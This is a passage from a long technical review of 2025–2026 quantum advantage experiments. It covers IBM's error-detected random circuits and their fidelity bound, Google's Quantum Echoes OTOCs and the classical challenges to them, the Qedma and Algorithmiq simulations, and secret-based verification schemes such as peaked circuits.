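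This estimate requires no model of how the hardware fails. Errors in the final readout lower the estimate. Correcting for them would raise it to 0.55, but the team based its bound on the uncorrected figure.

The method stops working when a circuit has many T gates, because they spread the state's description over exponentially many Pauli operators, most with averages close to zero. It then becomes hard for a classical computer to work out which operators to measure, and the quantum computer needs far more runs to distinguish each average from zero. The team could measure the fidelity directly for a circuit with 5 T gates, but not for one with 314. The smaller circuit gave the team one test of the bound.

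### Where the T gates go

A T gate commutes with Z but not with X or Y, so it is safe wherever every check acts as a Z or not at all. These are exactly the places where an accidental Z would go undetected. In the tiny circuit, a T gate on B between the controlled-Z gates leaves the check intact. A T gate on A at the same moment would break it, and C would sometimes read 1 even on a perfect machine.

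Ignoring this rule can make the checks reduce fidelity. Chongder and Kumar placed 16 T gates in their deepest six-qubit circuit without regard to the checks. The accepted runs had a fidelity of only 0.158, compared with 0.628 for the same circuit without checks, because the broken checks discarded good runs and kept bad ones.

The team chooses its checks before it inserts the T gates, since Martiel and Javadi-Abhari had found that the number of valid checks shrinks exponentially as a circuit gains non-Clifford gates. But more checks leave less room for T gates. Qiu and colleagues calculated the odds that a T gate can go in a given place when the local gates are random. It always can if no check acts there. If all the checks that act there use the same Pauli operator, the odds are one in three, because that operator has to be Z. If they use different operators, no T gate can go there. In Chongder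 and Kumar's deepest circuit, four checks reduced the number of places for T gates from 90 to about 14.

For the ring, the team considered placing T gates only directly after controlled-Z gates, which gave 4,672 possible places, two for each controlled-Z gate. The team removed T gates that would have been redundant. Some near the start have no effect because they act on qubits still in a simple state, and some near the end change only phases that don't affect the final measurement. Where two T gates were equivalent, the team dropped one at random. That left 314 T gates, the most the checks allow, so about one in 15 places received one.

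This is still far more than earlier proposals allowed. They put their non-Clifford operations at the beginning or end of the circuit, so the number of these operations could grow only in proportion to the number of qubits. Placing T gates throughout the circuit lets their number grow with the number of qubits times the depth. T gates add different amounts of difficulty depending on their position, which Qiu and colleagues later exploited.

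The two circuits are unusually well matched on IBM's hardware. A T gate requires no physical operation, because the control software shifts the phase of later microwave pulses instead. The Clifford circuit and the hard circuit therefore use pulses of the same length on the same schedule.

If the T gates introduced errors that the checks can detect, fewer runs would pass. The acceptance rate was 0.038% before the T gates were added and 0.040% afterwards, a difference within statistical error.

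### Why the fidelity can fall only slightly

Let F₁ be the fidelity of the accepted Clifford state and F₂ that of the accepted state with T gates. The theorem states that

F₂ ≥ F₁ − Pr(harmless fault | accepted fault)

A fault is the full pattern of Pauli errors in one run. It is accepted if no check detects it, and the accepted faults include the pattern with no errors. A harmless fault contains at least one error, passes every check and leaves the final Clifford state unchanged. The last term is the share of accepted runs with a harmless fault.

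Suppose that, of 1,000 accepted runs of the Clifford circuit, 370 have no errors, 10 have harmless faults and 620 have harmful ones. A harmful Pauli fault turns a Clifford state into one with no overlap with the ideal, so it contributes nothing to the fidelity. The other 380 runs contribute fully, and F₁ is 0.38. (Reading the fidelity as a share of runs like this is correct only for Clifford states with Pauli errors.)

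Inserting the T gates doesn't change which faults pass the checks, because the gates commute with the checks. The 370 error-free runs still give the ideal state. The 620 runs with harmful faults already contributed nothing to the fidelity, so they cannot lower it and may raise it slightly. Only the 10 runs with harmless faults can lower it, because a fault that leaves the Clifford state unchanged may alter the new state. In the worst case, all 10 contribute nothing, and F₂ is 0.37.

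A single qubit can show how a harmless fault becomes harmful. If its amplitudes for 0 and 1 are equal, an accidental X swaps them without changing the state. A T gate before the error makes the amplitudes differ in phase by an eighth of a turn, so swapping them produces a different state, whose fidelity with the intended state is ½.

Harmless faults are rare in a random Clifford circuit. An error that passes through many layers usually becomes an essentially random Pauli operator on all the qubits. The chance that this operator is one of the state's stabilizers, and so leaves the state unchanged, is about 1 in 2⁶⁴ for the ring. Most harmless faults therefore come from errors near the start, such as a Z on a qubit still at 0. The number of places where these errors can occur grows with the number of qubits, *n*, while the number of places for any error grows with *n*², so the harmless share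 of single errors shrinks roughly as 1/*n*. The proof also relies on the assumption that few combinations of errors cancel, which is plausible for random circuits but not proved there.

The team estimated the harmless share for this particular circuit, so the ring's bound does not depend on that argument. It simulated random faults with various noise strengths and mixtures of X, Y and Z errors, then sorted them by whether they passed the checks and whether they changed the state. This only requires tracking Pauli operators through Clifford gates, which is easy even for 64 qubits. The team estimated the largest possible loss of fidelity at 0.010, with a standard error of 0.001.

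### What the bound assumes

The theorem treats noise as random Pauli errors, but real gates also make systematic errors, such as rotating a qubit slightly too far every time. Such an error acts as several fault patterns at once, and their amplitudes can reinforce or cancel each other, which adds another possible loss to the theorem. The team removes this loss by twirling, which means inserting random Pauli operators before each controlled-Z gate and compensating ones after it. Twirling leaves the ideal circuit unchanged and averages the systematic errors into random Pauli errors.

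The averaging is imperfect in practice. The team twirled gates one at a time because twirling whole layers would have added more gates and lowered the fidelity. The team acknowledges that some interference between distant qubits may have survived. But in its simulations of a 16-qubit circuit, the loss stayed within the bound even without twirling.

The T gates must also be free of noise. The physical case for this is strong. Each T gate is a phase shift done in software, so its only imperfection comes from the clock that times the pulses, and the team cites an estimate of less than 10⁻⁸ for that error. The acceptance rate is weaker evidence. T gates are placed where the checks can't detect a Z error, so if each one came with an accidental Z, the acceptance rate would stay the same while the fidelity fell. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge this, but they consider such noise physically unrealistic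 and say their measurements with fewer T gates would have exposed it.

Finally, the noise has to be the same in both circuits. The acceptance rate drifted down over the five-hour session, so running one circuit after the other would have biased the comparison. The team interleaved the runs to spread the drift across both. A phase shift can also change the path a qubit takes during the next pulse, and with it the noise. The team notes this effect but neglects it for random circuits.

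The noise can vary from qubit to qubit and be correlated in space and time, as long as it does not depend on which Clifford gates the circuit contains. If errors favored the stabilizers of the Clifford state, F₁ would be high and F₂ could be low. That would require the hardware to produce errors matched to a global property of a randomly chosen circuit, which is hard to imagine happening by accident.

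These assumptions are weaker than those behind earlier fidelity estimates. XEB tracks fidelity only when noise is weak, similar across the chip and independent over time. Mirror circuits require noise that does not depend on the gates and is uniform within each layer. Still, IBM's claim that the computation "carries enough information to certify its own quality" is too strong. F₁ comes from separate runs of the Clifford circuit, and the allowance for harmless faults comes from simulated noise, so the guarantee depends on the argument connecting them to the hard circuit.

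### The figures for the ring and the line

The ring's bound is the lower confidence limit on F₁ minus the upper limit on the possible loss. The lower limit on F₁ is about 0.38 − 1.96 × 0.01 = 0.360, and the upper limit on the loss is about 0.010 + 1.96 × 0.001 = 0.012. The difference is 0.348. The team gets 0.349 from unrounded inputs, at 95% confidence.

The confidence limits assume that the average over the sampled stabilizers follows a bell curve. This is a standard approximation, but without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, the lowest limit on the fidelities measured in that session falls to only 0.11. That would still rule out pure noise, but it would be a much weaker guarantee.

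| | Line circuit | Ring circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Data qubits | 70 | 64 |
| Extra qubits for checks | 27 | 12 |
| Physical qubits in total | 97 | 76 |
| Layers of two-qubit gates | 70 | 73 |
| Two-qubit gates, without checks | 2,415 | 2,336 |
| T gates | 468 | 314 |
| Fidelity of the Clifford version | 0.32(1) | 0.38(1) |
| Fidelity gain from the checks | 29-fold | 131-fold |
| Accepted samples | 2,051 | 1,389 |
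| Sampling time | 16.1 minutes | 14.5 minutes |
| Fidelity bound | 0.284 | 0.349 |

A number in brackets is the standard error in the last digit, so 0.38(1) means 0.38 ± 0.01. The figures for the line circuit's samples, time and bound come from Manabe and colleagues.

At the Clifford circuit's acceptance rate, collecting 1,389 samples from the ring would take about 3.6 million runs. The paper's detailed results list 3.5 million runs, at the slightly higher rate measured with T gates. They also list a machine time of 972 seconds (16.2 minutes), while the main text gives 14.5 minutes. The difference in time doesn't affect the fidelity, but it would matter slightly in a speed comparison with a classical computer.

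The checks raised fidelity 29-fold on the line and 131-fold on the ring, and most of that difference comes from the ring's lower starting fidelity rather than from better checks. Without checks, the ring's fidelity was 0.0029, compared with roughly 0.011 for the line. With checks, the two are fairly close. The 131-fold figure is also imprecise, because the standard error on 0.0029 is about a sixth of its value.

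The 131-fold gain in fidelity came with a 990-fold drop in the sampling rate. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the purpose. The number of samples needed to resolve a statistical signal such as an XEB score is inversely proportional to the square of the fidelity, so the gain reduces it by a factor of about 17,000. Even at the lower sampling rate, the processor collects enough samples roughly 17 times sooner. High fidelity also makes the output harder to imitate, because a classical simulation must do more than a tiny fraction of the full calculation to match it. The slowdown is manageable on superconducting processors because they run quickly. It would be harder to manage on machines based on trapped ions or neutral atoms, which take much longer over each run.

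### Logical qubits without error correction

UChicago called the experiment "one of the world's largest error correction demonstrations to date", although it detected errors without correcting them. The experiment's "logical qubits" are single physical qubits. Martiel and Javadi-Abhari use the term for the qubits of the circuit that the checks protect.

The "code" in "spacetime code" consists of relations between Pauli operators at different places and times in the circuit. The standard measure of an ordinary error-detecting code is its distance, the smallest number of errors that can go undetected and cause damage. A distance-2 code detects every harmful single error. Martiel and Javadi-Abhari say their codes come with "no particular distance guarantees", and the ring's checks miss 7% of single errors. The team describes this as approaching the behaviour of a distance-2 code.

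An error-correcting machine would measure its checks repeatedly and work out a repair, so a run with errors could still succeed. Post-selection only improves the average quality of the runs that remain. In simulations, those runs behave as if each two-qubit gate had failed about 0.02% of the time, compared with about 0.18% for the physical gates.

Detection has an advantage over error mitigation, the other common way to get better results from noisy machines. Mitigation runs many versions of a circuit and uses the results to correct an average, which is useful for estimating a physical quantity. But a sampling task requires better individual strings, which post-selection can produce and mitigation can't. Detection also needs far fewer qubits than error correction, which is why the team could protect a circuit this large on a present-day chip.

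### The limits the team acknowledges

Martiel and colleagues write that error detection "is not scalable indefinitely", because the share of runs that survive shrinks as circuits grow. If errors strike independently and at the same rate, a circuit with twice as many gates as the ring would pass its checks about (3.83 in 10,000)² of the time, or once in 6.8 million runs. Collecting 1,389 samples from it at the same run speed would take about a month instead of a quarter of an hour. Halving the error rates would bring the time back down, so better hardware would allow larger circuits, but error detection can't replace error correction in the long run. Martiel and colleagues suggest that similar codes could eventually be part of an error-corrected machine.

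The bound is also device-dependent. It relies on a description of how IBM's hardware implements T gates and of its noise, and on records of the runs that IBM discarded. Someone who received only the 1,389 strings could not derive the bound, or even confirm that a quantum computer had produced the strings. The authors acknowledge that random circuits like theirs cannot be tested efficiently from their output alone.

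## The case for results that a second quantum computer can repeat

Two perfect machines running IBM's ring circuit would return different lists of strings, so some researchers prefer tasks that produce a definite number. Mi and Kechedzhi (2025), in *A verifiable quantum advantage*, call such a result verifiable because any working quantum computer should get the same value. They work at Google and were describing its Quantum Echoes experiment, which the company announced in October 2025.

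A result that a second quantum computer can repeat is usually an expectation value, the average of a measurement over many runs. Suppose a circuit leaves a qubit with an 80% chance of reading 0. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the expectation value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Two machines that each run the circuit 10,000 times will record different sequences of 0s and 1s, but both averages should fall within about 0.02 of 0.6. Magnetization, current and density are also expectation values, so an experiment on a natural material can sometimes replace the second computer.

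Random circuits are likely hard to simulate classically, but they rarely give useful expectation values. They spread information so thoroughly that a simple measurement averages close to zero, and the average shrinks exponentially as the circuit gets deeper. A useful task needs a value that is large enough to measure and still depends on the details of the circuit.

### How Quantum Echoes works

Google's solution was to have its Willow processor start with every qubit at 0, run a random circuit, disturb one qubit, run the circuit in reverse and measure a different qubit. Without the disturbance, this would be a mirror circuit, and the expectation value would be exactly 1. The value therefore depends on how the circuit spreads the disturbance to the measured qubit.

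The same thing happens with two qubits, A and B, that both start at 0. The circuit is a single controlled-NOT gate, which flips A when B is 1. At first the gate does nothing, because B is 0. The disturbance then flips B to 1. Reversing the circuit means applying the same gate again, and this time it flips A. A now reads 1, so the value is −1 instead of +1. In a large circuit, the disturbance reaches the measured qubit along a huge number of paths at once, and the value usually lies between −1 and +1.

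Physicists call this value an out-of-time-order correlator, or OTOC. Let U be the forward circuit, U† its reverse, B the disturbance and M the measured operator, which is a Z on one qubit. Writing B(t) for the sequence U†BU, the first-order OTOC is

C = ⟨B(t) M B(t) M⟩

The M on the right acts first and leaves the all-0 starting state unchanged, so it drops out. This leaves the expectation value of M after the machine has applied B(t), which is what the experiment described above measures.

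In a shallow circuit, the disturbance has not yet reached the measured qubit, so the value is 1 regardless of the gates. In a very deep circuit, the value is close to 0. At depths in between, it varies from one random circuit to the next. Mi and Kechedzhi report that this variation shrinks only as a power of the circuit's running time. This decay is slow enough for Willow to measure the variation.

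Google claims an advantage for the second-order OTOC, for which the machine goes through the loop twice and applies M in between. The paths can then reinforce or cancel one another, so a classical calculation has to track their signs as well as their sizes. Mi and Kechedzhi found that Monte Carlo methods, which work with probabilities and so lose the signs, make uncontrolled errors here. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) also describes higher-order OTOCs as much more sensitive than first-order ones to random Pauli operators inserted in the circuit, so a classical method that works at first order fails at higher orders.

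### Google's speed claim and the missing repeat

Willow measured second-order OTOCs on 65 qubits. *Quantum Advantage*, the review of tensor network methods, reports that each circuit took 2.1 hours, compared with an estimated 3.2 years on the Frontier supercomputer, a ratio of about 13,000. Google's team spent roughly ten person-years trying to undermine its own result and tested nine classical algorithms. As with the sampling experiments, the classical time is an estimate based on the best method the team knew.

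The comparison also has to specify an accuracy, because noise leaves Willow with only an approximate value. Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues (2026) explain Google's measure in *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*. It takes the values for many random circuits and expresses how far each one is from their average, in units of the typical spread between circuits. The signal-to-noise ratio is 1 divided by the typical error in those units, so a ratio of 3 means the typical error is a third of the spread. Numbers unrelated to the right answers score about 0.71, because two unrelated quantities with a spread of 1 typically differ by √2. The measure ignores the average because a classical computer can easily calculate it. A classical method matches the experiment if its ratio is at least as high as the experiment's.

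Calculating the ratio requires exact values, which classical computers can supply only for smaller circuits. Google's accuracy on the 65-qubit circuits therefore has to be inferred, much as its sampling fidelity was. Repeating the experiment on another quantum computer would be a more direct test, but that machine would need enough qubits and low enough errors to get through the loop twice. "Verifiable" here means that such a test is possible, though nobody appears to have published one by early December 2026.

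Google has also tried using molecules in place of a second quantum computer. In nuclear magnetic resonance, a laboratory technique for studying molecules, magnetic fields can put the spins of atomic nuclei through a similar echo. Google's researchers and their collaborators measured OTOCs on two organic molecules at the University of California, Berkeley, then simulated the experiment on Willow and used the results to improve models of the molecules' structure. Mi and Kechedzhi say this demonstration was not beyond classical computers. It is also a weaker check than repeating a calculation on a second quantum computer, because the researchers adjust unknown features of the molecule in the simulation until its results match the measurements.

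### Classical challenges to Quantum Echoes

Google's original tests left out tensor networks with belief propagation, a method that had already matched the results of some earlier quantum experiments. The method stores the quantum state as a grid of small arrays, one for each qubit, and trims them after each layer of gates to save memory. Belief propagation is a quick way to decide what to trim, but it is most accurate when the grid has few short loops, and Willow's square grid has many.

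Bermejo and colleagues, who all have Google affiliations, tried the method on two 23-qubit circuits from the experiment. With moderate computing resources, it failed to reproduce the values. When they replaced the two-qubit gates with ones that create little entanglement, the method worked on circuits of up to 28 qubits, so a programming fault is unlikely to explain the failure. The original circuits create so much entanglement that the method can discard almost none of the state, and the team concludes that an exact calculation would take less computation. The result rules out this promising method and others that compress the state similarly, but it doesn't rule out an algorithm that avoids storing the state.

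First-order OTOCs are much easier to simulate classically. A Monte Carlo method reproduced them for up to 40 qubits, and Google's team expects it to handle the largest first-order experiment, on 95 qubits, with a substantial but realistic amount of computing. *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC(1) in 1D* (Lewis, Mele and colleagues, November 2026), which also has Google co-authors, proves that a classical computer can approximate first-order OTOCs efficiently when the qubits lie on a line and the gates are random. The running time grows only as a power of the number of qubits, the circuit depth and the required accuracy.

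B(t) appears twice in the formula, so their algorithm follows both copies of the disturbance through the circuit together. Averaged over random gates, the pair has no effect on qubits that the disturbance has not reached, and it acts like an operation that swaps the two copies on qubits that the disturbance has thoroughly scrambled. When the qubits are arranged in a line, a single boundary separates these regions. The details of a particular circuit matter mainly near the boundary, so the algorithm keeps a full description only inside a short window around it.

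For *n* qubits and a window *w* qubits wide, the algorithm needs on the order of *n* × 16ʷ coefficients. With a window of three qubits, it closely matched exact results on 22 qubits and took about 0.07 seconds per circuit on an Apple M4 Max chip. Circuits of 100 qubits took about two seconds each. Exact calculations cannot check random circuits of that size, so the team also tested the algorithm on 512-qubit Clifford circuits with 768 T gates, because the structure of these circuits allows an exact check.

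Lewis and colleagues stress that the proof does not cover Google's experiment, which is second-order and runs on a two-dimensional grid. On a grid, the boundary is a line across the chip instead of a single point. For 64 qubits in a square, a straight boundary is eight qubits long, and a band three qubits wide along it contains 24 qubits. Describing that band fully takes about 8 × 10²⁸ coefficients, compared with 4,096 for a three-qubit window in a one-dimensional chain. For second-order OTOCs, the algorithm would also have to follow four copies of the disturbance, and gates at one boundary can create new boundaries.

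This second complication now looks less serious. *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics* (2026), also from November, gives an efficient method for computing first- and second-order OTOCs on a line. It applies to typical random circuits at the interesting depths, where the values vary most. Going through the loop twice is therefore not enough to make the problem hard, so the case for Google's result depends much more on the two-dimensional layout.

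No one has yet proved that the two-dimensional problem is hard. For specially chosen circuits, estimating even a first-order OTOC from the all-0 state can be as hard as any problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently, but this result gives little information about random circuits. Lewis and colleagues say that the structure that makes OTOCs reproducible could also help classical algorithms. That would be a problem for the approach, because an experiment needs this structure to produce a measurable signal.

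### Qedma's driven magnet

The two partner studies that IBM announced on 30 July also measure expectation values. In one, the Israeli company Qedma worked with IBM, BlueQubit and RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, to simulate a magnet driven in a repeating cycle. *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (Leviatan, Watad and colleagues, 2026) represents each of the magnet's spins by a qubit. All the qubits start at 0. Each cycle of the drive has three rounds, and in each round the processor rotates every qubit and then lets a third of the neighbouring pairs interact. The team measures the magnetization, the average of Z over the qubits.

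Most driven systems absorb energy until their magnetization settles at a steady value. In exact simulations of small systems, the team found settings at which the magnetization instead kept oscillating, with a period of about four drive cycles. The oscillation weakened as the system grew, and the team could not tell from simulations of 21, 28 and 35 qubits whether it would disappear in a very large magnet. IBM's processor added results for 51 and 74 qubits.

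The team fitted the five sizes with a formula in which the strength of the oscillation falls towards a constant. The small systems alone gave a constant of 0.0073, with a 68% interval from −0.0037 to 0.012, so it could have been zero. Adding the quantum results gave 0.0096, with an interval from 0.0081 to 0.011. This is good evidence for a lasting oscillation if the formula is right, but the formula has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only five points. It also applies only to ladder-shaped magnets up to two cells wide.

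The quantum results depend on error mitigation. Up to cycle 16, the team was able to use probabilistic error cancellation, which measures the processor's noise and inserts random operations that undo it on average. This gives an unbiased estimate if the noise model is accurate, but the number of runs grows quickly with the size of the circuit. For later cycles, up to the 30th, the team used zero-noise extrapolation, running the circuit with different amounts of added noise and extending the trend back to zero noise. This needs fewer runs, but the answer depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The two methods agreed in the cycles where the team used both.

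The classical methods lost accuracy earlier. Tensor networks with belief propagation matched the quantum results for about 12 cycles. After that, two calculations with different memory limits diverged, and the magnetization drifted upwards, contradicting the expected physics. Another method, run on RIKEN's Fugaku supercomputer, writes the measured operator as a sum of Pauli operators and drops the less important terms. Two calculations that kept about a trillion terms and ran on 12,888 nodes diverged after roughly seven cycles. Around cycle 15, both had a peak where the quantum data had a trough.

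A 21-qubit test suggested why, because the Pauli method recovered the oscillation only if it kept 10–20% of all possible terms, which would mean about 10³⁰ terms for 51 qubits. A third approach used a one-dimensional tensor network and rescaled the results to make up for lost accuracy. It came closer, and some of its 51-qubit curves looked like the quantum data. Leviatan and colleagues rejected it because the curves still changed with the memory limit and the correction gave inconsistent results at 74 qubits. Their decision seems reasonable, but the method deserves attention because a similar correction agreed with measurements from an earlier 56-qubit magnet simulation on a trapped-ion processor, as Xu, Wang and Zhao (2026) note in *QSim-Arena*.

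Qedma's team also repeated part of its calculation on a different kind of quantum computer, which Google has not yet done. It ran selected cycles of the 51-qubit magnet on Quantinuum's H2 and Helios, and the results agreed with IBM's within statistical error. A defect in IBM's chip or a mistake in the model of its noise is therefore unlikely to explain the results for those cycles.

The agreement is weaker support for the extrapolation, because both sets of results assume that the trend continues predictably down to zero noise. On the Quantinuum machines, the team used a simpler version of the method, increasing the noise by replacing gates with longer sequences that should have the same effect. If the trend doesn't continue as assumed, both sets of results could be wrong in the same direction, although machines with such different noise would probably be wrong by different amounts. The repeats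 also covered only selected 51-qubit points, while the conclusion about very large magnets also relies on the 74-qubit data.

In the press release, which appears in The Quantum Insider's *IBM and Qedma Demonstrate Error-Mitigated Quantum Simulation Beyond Classical Benchmarks*, the companies call this the first quantum advantage achieved with commercially available hardware and software. Leviatan and colleagues caution that better classical algorithms may reproduce the results, and that fundamental limits essentially rule out a lasting advantage based on error mitigation as circuits grow.

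### Algorithmiq's echo under changed noise

The other partner study, by Algorithmiq and IBM, measures the operator Loschmidt echo, a close relative of Google's OTOC (Barron, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026, *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification*). The processor again runs a circuit, disturbs the qubits and runs the circuit in reverse, but here the disturbance consists of small rotations, by an angle δ, on several qubits. With no rotation the echo is exactly 1. For small rotations it is about 1 − δ²C/2, where C is an OTOC. The main tests used δ = 0.3, which is large enough that higher-order correlators also contribute.

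The circuit uses 56 qubits and 1,488 two-qubit gates to model a material in which information moves quickly through some regions and slowly through others. The forward circuit consists of two nearly opposite halves, which differ only by extra rotations on a few qubits. Adjusting these rotations changes how hard the circuit is to simulate. If they are zero, the halves cancel and the simulation is easy, and less of the circuit cancels as the rotations get larger.

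The team corrects for noise by rescaling. With no disturbance, the answer should be 1. If the processor measures 0.4 instead, the team assumes that noise has reduced every signal to 40% of its proper value. A measurement of 0.2 with the disturbance then becomes 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. This works only if noise reduces both signals by the same factor. For each value of δ, the team collected 3.2 million runs in about 45 minutes.

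Of the two main classical methods, tensor networks with belief propagation agreed with the quantum results when the extra rotations were small, but failed to converge when they were large, even with 160 GPU-hours for each setting. The other, a Monte Carlo method based on Pauli operators, agreed only when the rotations were large. For rotations in between, the two methods and the quantum computer all gave different answers. The Monte Carlo method ignores some of the interference between paths, so Barron and colleagues are unsure how far to trust it even where it agrees with the experiment. Joseph Tindall's involvement strengthens the comparison, since he co-authored an earlier classical simulation of IBM's 127-qubit magnet experiment.

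To decide which answer to believe, the team changed the noise and checked whether the quantum estimate changed too. It lengthened the two-qubit gates from 96 to 128 nanoseconds, switched to a second IBM processor and added two kinds of artificial noise. Across the original setup and these four variations, the raw signals varied by a factor of two, but the rescaled values differed by at most 0.03. This is fairly strong evidence that the rescaling is sound, because an error in it would normally change with the amount of noise.

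The largest difference between the estimates, 0.03, does not bound their error, because all of them could be further than that from the true value. On shallower circuits, where the tensor network calculation is reliable, the team's rescaled signal was slightly too high. All five settings used the same rescaling, so they could all share a small error of this kind.

Probabilistic error cancellation can bound the error in a result if the noise model is accurate. The team tested the model in several ways, including on Clifford circuits with known answers, and then obtained estimates with error bounds for circuits with about 1,000 two-qubit gates. All of the estimates matched the tensor network values within those bounds, but classical computers could still handle these circuits. For the 1,488-gate circuit, the method would take too many runs at present error rates, though the team estimates that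 modest hardware improvements would make it feasible.

In its announcement, IBM (2026) called the study a demonstration of quantum advantage and said that no classical method had reliably covered the full range of settings in the eight months since the problem appeared on the tracker. Barron and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion, that the quantum estimate is the most credible of those they considered. The evidence supports this conclusion better, because disagreement among classical methods doesn't show that a better classical method is impossible.

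### Errors that repetition cannot expose

Noise pushes most expectation values towards zero, so two very noisy machines can agree perfectly. A repeated result is convincing only if noise would not produce the same value. Google's signal-to-noise ratio helps because a noisy machine cannot reproduce the pattern of values across many random circuits. Qedma's oscillation also helps to some extent, since noise alone would not be expected to produce peaks and troughs at the right cycles.

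If a team makes a mistake when it turns a model of a material into a list of gates, every quantum computer that runs those gates will return the wrong number. A laboratory experiment on the material itself could expose the mistake, as could a second quantum computer if a different team wrote its circuit from scratch. The choice of second machine also matters. Algorithmiq's test on another IBM processor varied the amount and distribution of noise, but Quantinuum's trapped ions gave Qedma a more independent comparison.

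Even a perfect repeat does not show that the task is hard for classical computers. Xu and colleagues list several simulation experiments whose advantage shrank as classical methods improved, including IBM's 127-qubit simulation of a magnet and a quantum-annealing experiment on up to 567 qubits. Expectation values can be easier to compute classically than samples, because a classical method needs to get only one average right and can ignore most of the quantum state.

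No outside group appears to have published a classical reproduction of either partner study by early December 2026. Algorithmiq's problem had been public for about a year by then, but Qedma's full paper had been out for only four months.

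## The case for answers that an ordinary computer can check

Qedma could check its magnet results on a second quantum computer because it had access to one and trusted the people who ran it. Someone who rents a quantum computer over the internet may have neither that access nor that trust. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, calls this the untrusted-server scenario. The customer sends a circuit, gets back a list of strings, and has to decide from the list alone whether a quantum computer produced it. As Hangleiter notes, IBM and Chicago's device-dependent bound helps only people who trust the experimenters.

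The strictest view of quantum advantage is that a demonstration should convince this customer through device-independent verification. This requires only the output and a classical calculation, with no assumptions about the hardware, its noise or its operator's honesty.

### Factoring as the model

Factoring meets this standard, and LaRose calls it perhaps the most obvious candidate for an easily verified advantage. The customer can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, regardless of how the operator found them. The machine can also be unreliable, because the customer can reject wrong factors immediately and only one run has to succeed. If no classical computer can factor a number of that size, a correct answer must have come from a quantum computer.

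That last condition rules out present machines. Factoring 15 on a quantum computer doesn't show an advantage, because a number has to be hundreds of digits long to be out of classical reach. According to Hangleiter, the algorithms that threaten today's encryption need thousands of logical qubits and billions of gates. ("Logical" here means error-corrected, unlike the logical qubits in IBM's announcement.) Today's processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits and can run thousands of gates before noise drowns the signal. At an error rate of 0.1% per gate, the chance of running a million gates without an error is about 1 in 10⁴³⁵. Post-selection can't overcome those odds, so factoring numbers that large needs full error correction.

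*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Quantumness* (2026) describes another family of tests that an ordinary computer can check. They are based on learning with errors, the problem of solving a system of linear equations that contain small random errors. These tests have strong mathematical support, but they also need circuits far beyond present hardware.

### Secrets planted in a circuit

The near-term substitutes also give the verifier a secret that makes checking easy, but they put it into a circuit small enough to run soon. Dan Shepherd and Michael Bremner proposed the first such test in 2009. The verifier chooses a secret string of 0s and 1s and builds a circuit whose samples tend to have an even number of 1s in the positions where the secret has a 1. If the secret is 1011, the verifier checks the first, third and fourth bits of each sample. A quantum computer that runs the circuit correctly gives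 an even number about 85% of the time. Coin flips give 50%, and the best classical strategy that Shepherd and Bremner knew gave 75%. With a thousand samples, the gap between 75% and 85% is about seven standard errors.

Shepherd's thesis, *Quantum Complexity* (2010), explains that the verifier tests only for this bias, not for the correct distribution. Later work gave evidence that the circuits are hard to simulate, but this hardness does not protect the test against someone who can work out the secret from the circuit's description.

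Kahanamoku-Meyer found a way to do so in *Forging quantum data* (2019). The verifier has to publish the circuit, which amounts to a table of 0s and 1s. The 75% strategy picks two random strings, *d* and *e*, selects the rows of the table that share an odd number of 1s with each of them, and adds those rows together bit by bit, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The table contains the secret as part of an error-correcting code, which turns *d* and *e* into two longer strings. The sum passes the verifier's check if at least one of these has an even number of 1s. Each has an even number half the time, so the sum passes 75% of the time.

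Kahanamoku-Meyer improved the method by keeping *d* fixed and varying only *e*. If *d* is an even case, every sum passes the check. Each sum then gives a linear equation in the bits of the secret, and a computer can solve for the secret once it has enough equations. If *d* is an odd case, the attacker finds no valid secret and tries another *d*. Using a single processor thread, the algorithm recovered the secret from every circuit tested, a thousand at each size up to hundreds of qubits. It also solved a $25 challenge that Shepherd and Bremner had posted online.

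In *Instantaneous Quantum Polynomial-Time Sampling and Verifiable Quantum Advantage* (2023), Bremner, Cheng and Ji repaired the scheme and tested it against a generalized version of this attack. David Gross and Hangleiter then found other ways to extract the secret from the repaired version.

### BlueQubit's peaked circuits

A simpler secret is a single string that the circuit produces far more often than any other. The verifier knows the string from building the circuit and only has to look for it in the samples. Aaronson and Zhang (2024) proposed these "peaked" circuits in *On verifiable quantum advantage with peaked circuit sampling*. They added layers of adjustable gates to a random circuit and trained those gates until one string stood out. But the training requires simulating the whole circuit, so it works only on circuits that a classical computer can simulate.

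In October 2025 BlueQubit, the company that later ran the Nighthawk r2 experiment, described a way around this limit. In *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits*, Gharibyan, Mullath and colleagues (2025) began with a shallow peaked circuit and inserted a long random circuit followed by its inverse. The two cancel out, so the insertion makes the circuit much deeper but preserves the peak. A classical computer could easily cancel them too if they were recognizable. To hide them, the team retrained small groups of gates so that their angles no longer matched, replaced other groups with different gates that do nearly the same thing, and swapped qubits throughout the circuit.

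Quantinuum's H2 processor ran a version with 56 qubits and 1,917 two-qubit gates in about two hours. The peak had a probability of about 10%, so a perfect machine would have returned it about 200 times in 2,000 samples. H2 returned it 17 times, which is still overwhelming evidence because a blind guess has a 1 in 2⁵⁶ chance of being right.

The classical methods the team tried stopped finding the peak at around 700 gates. IBM's article *Quantum Advantage Tracker* gives BlueQubit's extrapolated classical time as 3.2 million years. The paper's own estimates range from years on the largest supercomputers to about 300 million hours (34,000 years) for one tensor network method, a figure the team extrapolated from limited data. Gharibyan and colleagues had no proof that their circuits were hard for classical computers, so they claimed only a "heuristic" advantage and invited others to challenge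 it.

### How "unswapping" found the peak

In *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits*, Kremer and Dupuis (2026), both at IBM, found the peak of the 1,917-gate circuit in 68 minutes on one GPU. Their method starts near the middle of the circuit, where the inserted random circuit meets its inverse, and works outwards. It stores the combined effect of the gates processed so far as a chain of arrays, one for each qubit, with links between neighbours. The more the two sides of a link depend on each other, the larger the link must be, and large links take a lot of memory and time. At the start the chain represents doing nothing, so every link has size 1. As the method absorbs gates from both sides of the midpoint, each gate should roughly cancel its inverse, which keeps the links small.

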